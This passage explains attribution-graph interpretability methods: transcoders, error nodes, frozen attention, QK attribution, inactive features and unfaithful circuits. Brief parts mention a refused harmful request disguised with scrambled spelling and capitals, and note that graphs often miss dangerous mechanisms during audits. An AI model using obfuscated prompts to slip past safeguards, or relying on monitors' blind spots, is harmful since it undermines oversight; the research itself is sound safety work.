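Features and tokens account for about the same share of each node's input in both graphs, yet the CLT's replacement score is much higher. Its shorter paths are a likely reason. On the Copenhagen prompt, where the per-layer graph had a long chain of near-identical features, the average path length from a token to the output was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it describes the original network better. If the original network performs the steps that the CLT skips, the CLT's graph is the less accurate one despite its higher score.

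Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on the small open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are well above the scores for the "telephone" prompt, but they come from different networks and prompts. Their example prompt, "The opposite of 'large' is", has a replacement score of 0.77 and is simpler than most of the text in Anthropic's test set.

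The replacement score is computed from a graph in which the errors have been added back, so the output is correct whatever the score. Despite its name, the score therefore does not measure how well the replacement model works by itself. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski group it with reconstruction error.

### Cutting the graph down to a readable size

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand and call the choice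 arbitrary.

Everything pruned from a graph counts as error when its scores are calculated. Pruning F1 from the example above would reduce the replacement score to 0, because the token's only path to the output goes through F1. Completeness would fall to about 0.38.

For another invented acronym, they published the effect of several thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
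| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the default removes about three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17, so the unexplained share of the weighted input rises from 13% to 30%. More than half of that 30% could probably be explained by features that the researchers had but chose to leave out of the graph.

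Pruned graphs for longer prompts often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, since every token position adds its own active features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce the number of nodes by training SAEs on the network's average state over a conversation turn. Their graphs have nodes for each turn instead of each token, which makes long conversations manageable but loses detail about individual words.

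### Labels are human judgements

The calculations so far produce a network of numbered features, and someone has to interpret those features before the network can serve as an explanation. Features in early layers often respond to a specific word, and features in late layers often make a specific word more likely as output, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked at which other features they connect to. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

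Human labels can also be wrong. Labels for arithmetic features are easy to check, because researchers can run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see when a feature is active. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. After seeing only example passages, the researchers had thought it responded to any sum ending in 5, which would include 7 + 8. They suspect they make worse mistakes with features for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, where no such check exists.

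A feature's activity on a single prompt can be misleading too. Birardi and Paulo studied a feature in the open model Gemma-2-2B that looks like a detector for "is" because it is active on that word in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they had a language model write a few similar prompts, they found that the feature was also active on "the" and "as", typically just before "capital". They relabelled it as a feature that promotes saying "capital".

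### Grouping features into supernodes

Several features in a graph often seem to have the same role. On the "DAG" prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for completing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into a *supernode*, which they treat as one unit. The simplified diagrams in their paper consist of supernodes.

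The researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. The supernode for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities and one polysemantic feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him. They tried several automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

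Neither score applies to the simplified diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the computation these cover, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that identify a prompt as a maths problem. A diagram therefore shows what the researchers considered important, but not how much of the output it accounts for.

Birardi and Paulo scored one set of hand-made supernodes for the Dallas prompt and compared it with their own rule-based grouping, which assigns each feature to a group according to where it is active across several prompts:

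| Grouping | Features used | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| By rule | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

These scores count only the grouped features as explained, so a grouping with more than 20 times as many features has a large advantage. They are not evidence that the rules sort features more sensibly. When Birardi and Paulo used each grouping to change the network's answer to Austin, the two succeeded for 40 and 38 of 49 other states. The rules may mainly help by saving time, since an experienced researcher reportedly takes around two hours to read a single graph by hand. *ADAG* also has a language model write each group's description, based on what activates the group and what the group promotes.

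Supernodes are partly a response to *feature splitting*, in which training divides a concept into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no general feature for saying "during" in the CLT. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the CLT got larger.

Each of these narrow features may still represent something real, such as a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next. But when a researcher labels a supernode "say 'during'" on two prompts, the label may refer to a different set of features on each. This makes it hard to tell whether the network uses the same mechanism for both prompts. A smaller CLT would have more general features but reproduce less of the network's computation.

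When features split, a specific feature sometimes also takes over cases that a more general one would otherwise cover, which researchers call feature absorption. The general feature might then respond to every American city except New York and Los Angeles, so the label "American cities" would be wrong for the most common examples. Some researchers have proposed training features at several levels of generality together, so that a broad concept and its narrower versions can coexist.

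### Why a graph describes only one prompt

Almost everything in a graph depends on the prompt. The set of active features, their activations, the attention patterns, the normalisation and the error constants all come from one run of the original network. Changing "Digital" to "Medical" in the prompt therefore requires a new run and a new graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simpler curve that matches the original at a chosen point but may be far off elsewhere.

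A graph can therefore show how the local model reached "DAG" on this prompt, but not that the model completes every acronym this way. Researchers can look for the same pattern in graphs for other prompts, although feature splitting makes the comparison difficult.

The virtual weights offer a possible way around this, because part of each weight is the same for every prompt. A source feature can affect a target by three routes: directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, or through other features. Only the direct route at the same token position has a strength that does not depend on the prompt. For a CLT, it is

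V_st = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers before t) · (encoder vector of t)

Calculating this number for every pair of features would give a map of the whole replacement model. The map would leave out everything that attention heads carry between positions, but it would apply to any prompt.

The main obstacle is *interference*. Millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. As a result, nearly every pair has some connection, whether or not it serves a purpose. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames has a weight of 0.9 to a feature for chess openings, and the two are never active on the same text. The connection looks strong but has no effect on what the network does.

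Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. They took 1,000 features from the 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in that text. They treat this as suggestive, because a larger sample might contain text on which some of those pairs do interact.

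One remedy is to weight each connection by how active the source is when the target is active. For a source i and a target j, they calculate

TWERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]

where E stands for the average over a large amount of text, and TWERA is short for target-weighted expected residual attribution. For the surname and chess features, a_j a_i is always zero, so the weight of 0.9 becomes 0. A connection with a weight of only 0.1, from a feature that always has an activation of 5 when the target is active, becomes 0.5. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

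The example also shows that a very weak connection can rank highly just because two features often occur together, so the ranking may reflect the text more than the network. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably keeps another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero even though it matters a great deal.

The other remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow kind of text. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Haiku with 10,000 addition prompts, keeping the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For instance, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This let them describe a mechanism that applies to many sums, but addition suits this method unusually well because they could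 test every possible input.

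## What error nodes and frozen attention hide

Because researchers add the reconstruction errors back, a local replacement model would match the original network on its prompt even with a useless transcoder, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. In *DifFRACT*, the local replacement models for three image generators were about equally exact, but the experiments based on their graphs worked better for some generators than for others. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing a set of features chosen from the graphs still ruined about a third of the pictured objects.

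### How an error node ends a trace

The trouble with the added errors is that they are constants. For a per-layer transcoder, let x₀ be the input that an MLP layer received when researchers ran the original network on the prompt. The local replacement model then computes

output = TC(x) + [MLP(x₀) − TC(x₀)]

The part in brackets is the stored error. If x is x₀, the two transcoder terms cancel and leave the true output. For any other input, the original network's output differs from the local model's by

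[MLP(x) − TC(x)] − [MLP(x₀) − TC(x₀)]

This is how much the reconstruction error has changed. The local model is accurate on a new input only if the transcoder's reconstruction error there is the same as on the original input.

Suppose the original layer outputs 3 and the transcoder predicts 2.6, so the stored error is 0.4. A researcher then suppresses an earlier feature. The original layer's output falls to 1, but the transcoder's prediction falls only to 1.8. The local model still adds 0.4 and gives 2.2, more than twice the true output.

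In the graph, the 0.4 appears as an error node. Ameisen and colleagues write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere", since no arrows lead into them, but that part of the output had causes in the original network. If it came from the word "Digital" in the prompt, the graph makes "Digital" look less important than it was. A researcher can still calculate how strongly the error node pushes each later feature, which shows where the unexplained part enters the computation. But the graph doesn't show what the error represents or which tokens produced it.

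A single missing feature can cut off a long path. If one per-layer transcoder had lacked its feature in the Copenhagen chain, an error node would have taken the feature's place, and a researcher tracing back from the answer would have had to stop there. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. They list a lower risk of chain-breaking as one advantage of a CLT, which needs fewer links.

A clear example of a failed trace is a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling and irregular capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, and features related to refusal were active where its reply began. But the graph didn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful, because nearly all the nodes on the words of the request were error nodes.

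Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the prompt was very different from typical text and the CLT was likely to predict the network's activity poorly. The refusal suggests that Haiku itself had extracted enough from the scrambled words to identify the request. If so, the graph left out the part of the computation that mattered. This also complicates the use of graphs in safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose.

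### Whether the errors are noise

Reconstruction errors seem to be more than noise, which would blur a graph without hiding any particular concept. Most of the research on this question concerns SAEs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE's error can be predicted from the state the SAE was reconstructing. They fitted a linear formula on 150,000 of about 247,000 states from open language models and tested it on the rest. If the errors had been noise, the formula would have predicted almost nothing. Depending on the SAE, it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's size.

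Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. This suggests that scale alone won't remove the errors, as does another result. The researchers split each error into the part that the formula could predict and a remainder, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size however many features the SAE had.

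They then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part was less accurate, and its features were harder to interpret. The nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts that a bigger SAE would learn, but it still worsened the network's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

SAE errors have structure, but a 2024 comparison by Gurnee is not good evidence that they are unusually damaging. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee reported that replacing a network's state with an SAE's version of it damaged predictions more than a random change of the same size did. Two later groups found that the effect disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real states. A likely reason is that a completely random change mostly affects directions the network hardly uses, so it does less damage.

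Some of the structure in the errors comes from training one SAE to cover too many subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for the same network, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left smaller errors, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear. The general-purpose SAEs left more structure that a linear formula could predict and that their features could in principle have represented. Researchers studying one subject could therefore shrink the errors by training SAEs on that subject, but the part that is hard to capture would remain.

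The errors in the attribution graphs described so far come from transcoders, so these results may not carry over exactly, but some evidence suggests that transcoder errors are partly linear too. In the joint review of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues report that per-layer transcoders with a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the layer's input to the prediction, had lower reconstruction errors than those without one, given the same number of active features.

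In GPT-2, however, the lower errors did not lead to better replacement scores. The reviewers suspect that the skip connections carry errors forward from earlier layers and amplify their effect. They also trained a set of transcoders further to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions improved, but to the reviewers' surprise the replacement score did not. Smaller errors and closer predictions therefore don't guarantee that a computation is easier to trace.

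### What a frozen attention pattern leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns removes part of the explanation without any sign of the omission in the graph or its scores, whereas error nodes appear in the graph and lower its scores.

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another called a key at each position it can draw on. The product of the query and a key is an attention score. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, which determine how much the head takes from each position. A graph treats these shares as fixed, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the head took it from that word.

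Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has arrows from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the output "Sally", meaning the model produced "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. But "visiting" and "sad" also appeared earlier, and the graph doesn't show why the attention heads copied the name instead of one of those words.

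Earlier research had already found an answer in very small transformers, which contain *induction heads* that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The graph leaves out the important fact that "Sally" followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see this as a step backwards from the older methods.

In another prompt, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the graph, this answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and also from a direct path between the letter B in the question and the letter B in the answer. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Their experiments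 showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only guess how the features led to the letter B.

Frozen attention can also make a word look irrelevant. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects what the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show.

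The researchers chose case studies in which attention patterns were not the interesting part, and they report that for many other prompts this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". The completeness and replacement scores don't detect the problem, because they only measure how much comes from error nodes. An arrow from "Sally" to "Sally" counts as fully explained even though the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally".

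### Attributing attention to pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill in part of what was missing. It relies on the fact that an attention score, before softmax, is a simple product:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position where the head is gathering information, x_k is the residual stream at a position it might take it from, and W_QK is a table of numbers that belongs to the head and doesn't depend on the prompt. If one writes each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs. A query-side feature i and a key-side feature j contribute

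a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

where a is a feature's activation and v is its vector. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution, after the query and the key. The terms add up to the exact score, and researchers can list them from largest to smallest and read off which pairs of concepts drew the head to a position.

Suppose, with made-up numbers for the multiple-choice question, that a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2 at the end of the prompt, a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on option B, and the fixed factor for the pair is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for B. If the scores for A and C are 0 and the softmax covers only these three positions, B gets about 91% of the attention.

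The same example shows a limit of the method. If something also raised A's score to 3, B's share would fall to about 49%, even though every term in B's score stayed the same. To explain why a head attends to one position, researchers may also have to explain why it does not attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to look by hand for the competing positions that matter.

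Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. An arrow in an ordinary attribution graph combines all the routes by which one feature reaches another. In a model with ten heads per layer, information crossing three attention layers can go through any one of the ten heads or bypass them all at each layer. That makes 11³ = 1,331 routes, not counting stops at different token positions. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features, even with cross-layer transcoders.

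Kamath and colleagues therefore stopped using transcoders for these graphs. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew arrows only between features in neighbouring layers, so that information can pass through at most one head per arrow. The contribution of head h to the arrow from a source s to a target t, which they call its head loading, is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

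O_h V_h is the fixed transformation that head h applies to what it copies, and the last factor is the share of the head's attention from the target's position p_t that goes to the source's position p_s.

This gives up the linear effects that made transcoders attractive, because the arrows now have to pass through the original MLP neurons. The numbers may therefore hold only very close to the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that break up the attention routes without relying on SAEs for the whole residual stream. Errors built up from layer to layer in both, and error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

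### What the method recovers

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered a part of the explanation that the March graph left out. It found a small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the text. Their scores came from two kinds of pairs, one that draws the heads to names in general and another that draws them to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by carrying information to it from the first "Aunt".

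Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in the chosen heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads for this. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending. They did not study how the model uses word order, which would matter in a text with several aunts.

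In the multiple-choice question, the heads that lead to the letter B attend to "correct answer" features. They do this regardless of context, but more strongly when other features indicate that the model has to pick an option. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on B and added them to A or C. The model's answer changed, which they regard as confirmation.

That leaves the question of how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War II" in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other words.

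The method also produced an unexpected result. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases the graph showed fairly similar features on the word "banana" feeding into the answer, but different attention heads carried the information. One group, called concordance heads, attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another, called discordance heads, attends to it when the colour doesn't fit. There was no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of a banana and then compares it with the one in the question.

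An ordinary attribution graph would have hidden this difference because it adds the contributions of all heads together. To test the idea, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" feature in the input to these heads, and the model's answer to the yellow question changed from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model works out the sum first. The researchers call their conclusion preliminary, and they don't yet know how many kinds of facts these heads can check.

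Other groups have since tried to make attention easier to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training a network further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Researchers then needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the strength of an average arrow in the graph. But this graph explains the retrained network, so anyone using it to understand the original still has to show that the extra training did not change the original's mechanisms.

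Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* announces support for "complete replacement models", developed by a team at Fudan University. The graphs these models produce contain interpretable nodes for attention as well as for MLP features, and visitors to the site can generate them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. This is not yet the standard form of the method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes circuit tracing as replacing the MLP layers and keeping the original attention.

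### Features that matter because they are inactive

A graph shows only the features that were active on the prompt, which keeps it manageable. But sometimes the model's answer depends on a feature being inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example in how Haiku handles questions about people. When the model acts as an assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are inactive, and the model answers "basketball". For a question about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, nothing suppresses these features, and the model declines to answer.

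Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0.8 and receives an input of 2 from features for the assistant's role. If the Michael Jordan features contribute −3, the total is −1, which is below the threshold, so the feature outputs zero. Neither the feature nor the −3 arrow that switched it off appears in the graph. A reader sees the path from Michael Jordan to basketball, but not that the same Michael Jordan features also suppressed the "can't answer" feature.

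The omission matters most when the model makes something up. Lindsey and colleagues studied a case in which Haiku gave a wrong answer when naming a paper by a real researcher. They found some evidence that the model recognized the researcher's name and that this recognition suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though the model lacked knowledge of the papers. Explaining the mistake requires explaining why those features were inactive, but the default graph has no nodes for them.

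Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect which ones matter. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this gives up one of the method's main benefits, the ability to reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for. They found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features that were active on at least one of the two. This works when a researcher can think of the right comparison. For future work, they also suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

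### A quarter of prompts, and what a clean graph is worth

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they say this figure is hard to measure precisely. It depends on what they found satisfying and which prompts they chose, so it is not the chance of success on an arbitrary prompt. They add that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate dates from March 2025, before the work on attention made some of the failures easier to explain.

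One well-tested example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but the low success rate is a serious problem for showing that one is absent. Lindsey and colleagues write that the method might "get lucky" and reveal a dangerous process inside a model, but that there is a very significant likelihood it would miss one. They think finding nothing wrong should count as only "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous".

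A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism. Assume that a graph would reveal it a quarter of the time if it existed, borrowing that figure purely for illustration, and that graphs never raise false alarms. After a graph that shows nothing wrong, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

With a method that revealed such mechanisms 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.6%.

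Drawing more graphs helps only so much, because graphs made in the same way omit the same kinds of information. If each of ten graphs had an independent one-in-four chance of revealing the mechanism, all ten would miss it only about 6% of the time. But a mechanism that depends on where attention heads attend, or on a feature that stays inactive, can be missing from all ten.

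## How a replacement can match the outputs and still compute differently

A transcoder with no reconstruction error would give graphs without error nodes, so the completeness and replacement scores would both be 1 before pruning. Its features could still reach the right outputs by steps that the original network does not take. Ameisen and colleagues say of their own method that a CLT with zero error on the kind of text it was trained on might have learned a different function, and might make large errors on other text.

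Mechanistic faithfulness is therefore a separate problem from reconstruction error, and neither graph score measures it.

### Two ways to get the same product

Suppose someone multiplies 23 by 14. The usual school method splits the 14, works out 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230, and adds them to get 322. An older method halves one number, dropping any remainder, while doubling the other:

| Halve | Double |
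|---|---|
| 14 | 23 |
| 7 | 46 |
| 3 | 92 |
| 1 | 184 |

It then adds the doubled numbers that stand next to odd numbers: 46 + 92 + 184 = 322.

Both methods give the correct answer for every pair of whole numbers, so no list of questions and answers can show which one a person used. Her notes could, because 230 appears only in the first method and 184 only in the second. Changing a number partway through the calculation could also distinguish the methods. If someone changed the 230 in her notes to 240, the school method would give 332, while a person using the other method would have no 230 to change.

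A transcoder can also depart from the original network's computation by memorising particular inputs. Similarly, a person might memorise a hundred products instead of learning to multiply. She is easier to catch than someone who multiplies correctly by a different method, because she fails on the first product outside her list.

### A copy that memorises

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a short note from Anthropic's interpretability team, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Olah writes that he had underappreciated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. A transcoder can perform the wrong computation, while an awkward set of SAE features makes a network harder to understand but does not misrepresent what a layer's state contains.

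The original network in his example turns every number in its input into its absolute value, so −0.7 becomes 0.7. It uses two neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each input number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. When Olah trained a transcoder on such inputs, the transcoder's features matched the original neurons almost exactly.

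He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in about 5% of the training data. The original network treats p like any other input. The transcoder learned a special feature for it, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. Its contribution to the output is

p · ReLU(k (p · x) − b)

where k and b are learned numbers. The feature becomes active when the first three inputs are high together, and it writes all three outputs at once. The features that normally handle those three inputs had shifted so that they stayed inactive on p.

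The sparsity penalty encourages this during training. Suppose three separate features handle p, each with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1. Under the tanh penalty described earlier, with c = 3, their total penalty is 3λ × tanh(3) ≈ 2.99λ. A single datapoint feature with the decoder vector p, whose length is about 1.73, produces the same output with a penalty of λ × tanh(5.2) ≈ 1.00λ, about two-thirds less. Olah found that the memorising was controlled by the product of how often p recurred and how strongly training favoured sparsity.

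Ordinary training text also contains passages that recur word for word, such as software licences. The original network may well have memorised these passages itself, in which case a datapoint feature would describe it faithfully. The feature alone doesn't show whether the original network memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

A hand-made copy shows what goes wrong. We consider only the first three numbers and assume they are never negative. The feature for x₁ computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), the features for x₂ and x₃ work the same way, and the datapoint feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2).

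| Input | Original output | Copy's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

If the training data contained only p and inputs with a single non-zero number, this copy would have no reconstruction error at all.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

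The last row of the table points to a possible remedy. Lowering the first input from 1 to 0.9 should lower only the first output, but in the copy it lowers all three. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities, with one row for each output and one column for each input. At p, the two Jacobians are:

| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
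| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposes to penalise the difference during training:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 here even though the reconstruction error at p is zero. Computing the full tables for a real layer would take too many resources, so he nudges the input in a random direction v and compares the two responses, ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖². In the example, nudging along (1, 1, 1) gives 12 and nudging along (1, −1, 1) gives 4. The average over all eight combinations of signs is 6, the same as for the full tables.

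Jacobians are informative about mechanisms because, in a ReLU layer, they are built from the input and output weights of the active neurons. They don't depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the neurons. In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the datapoint feature but left the features for the three affected inputs slightly distorted.

Olah lists two difficulties with matching the Jacobian. First, the match could be spurious, because a transcoder could change its Jacobian with almost no added sparsity penalty by learning features that have large weights but are barely active. Second, if the original network is in superposition, its Jacobian contains by-products that the transcoder shouldn't copy. A concept spread over ten neurons would leave one strong pattern in the Jacobian and nine weak ones, which come from the other things those neurons help represent. He therefore wants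 training to encourage a match without requiring a perfect one. He also asks readers to treat the whole note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

His second point matters for interpreting the low Jacobian agreement that Shabalin and Piotrowski found for transcoders, because superposition is a reason not to expect a perfect match. But in the late layers, the original network's most active neurons, with no further training, agreed with the full layer at least as well as the transcoder did. When Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the training so that the remaining features became combinations of a few neurons, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Apparently, features closer to the network's own parts can reconstruct almost as well as those that ordinary training finds.

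### A two-step chain rewritten as single steps

Olah argues that having to match the original network after every layer limits how differently a transcoder can compute. If a sorting program had to match another program's memory after every step, the two would probably have to be the same program. This argument is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to the outputs of later layers.

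*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, demonstrates the problem on a network whose steps are known because the researchers set the weights by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

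One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer has one neuron, which checks whether both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the features each activate on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four detect that one of the XORs is false. These features write i directly through their decoders for the second layer.

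Original network: inputs → e, f, g, h → i

CLT: inputs → e, f, g, h, and separately inputs → i

The CLT matches the network's state after each layer, but it computes the second layer's result from the original inputs, not from the first layer's result. A graph based on it would show no arrow from the intermediate values to the answer. Per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut. In the same experiment, the per-layer version's second layer took e, f, g and h as inputs and was active exactly when the expression was true.

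Changing the intermediate values would expose the difference. In the first row of the table, removing e before the second layer uses it changes the original network's answer from 1 to 0. The CLT's answer would stay at 1 because it doesn't depend on e.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose that c and the activation are both 1, and that each decoder vector has length 1:

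One feature that writes to one layer: tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 λ

One feature that writes to two layers: tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89 λ

Two features that write to one layer each: 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 λ

Having an already active feature write to another layer adds only 0.13 λ to the training loss, while activating a separate feature there adds 0.76 λ. When both options reconstruct equally well, training therefore favours the shortcut of reusing the active feature.

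Replacing a chain of steps with direct lookups takes many features, because the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no input. The researchers acknowledge that shortcuts that work for 16 inputs may be infeasible in a language model. But the penalty applies only to active features, so a CLT with millions of features can store many lookups while keeping few features active.

The researchers considered the most promising fix to be adding up the lengths of the individual decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. In the example, the penalty for a feature that writes to two layers would then be λ tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 λ, which is still far less than 1.52 λ because tanh levels off. This may explain why a reader who tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

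Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five layers, a CLT for an 80-layer network would need 390 layer-to-layer decoders instead of 3,240, so it would also take much less compute to train. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, but could not jump from the first layer to the last. The proposal was untested when it was made.

### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

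Nobody knows the true steps a real language model takes, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 under matched conditions. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number stayed about the same across layers in the per-layer transcoders. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT features' direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' features contributed about equally at every depth.

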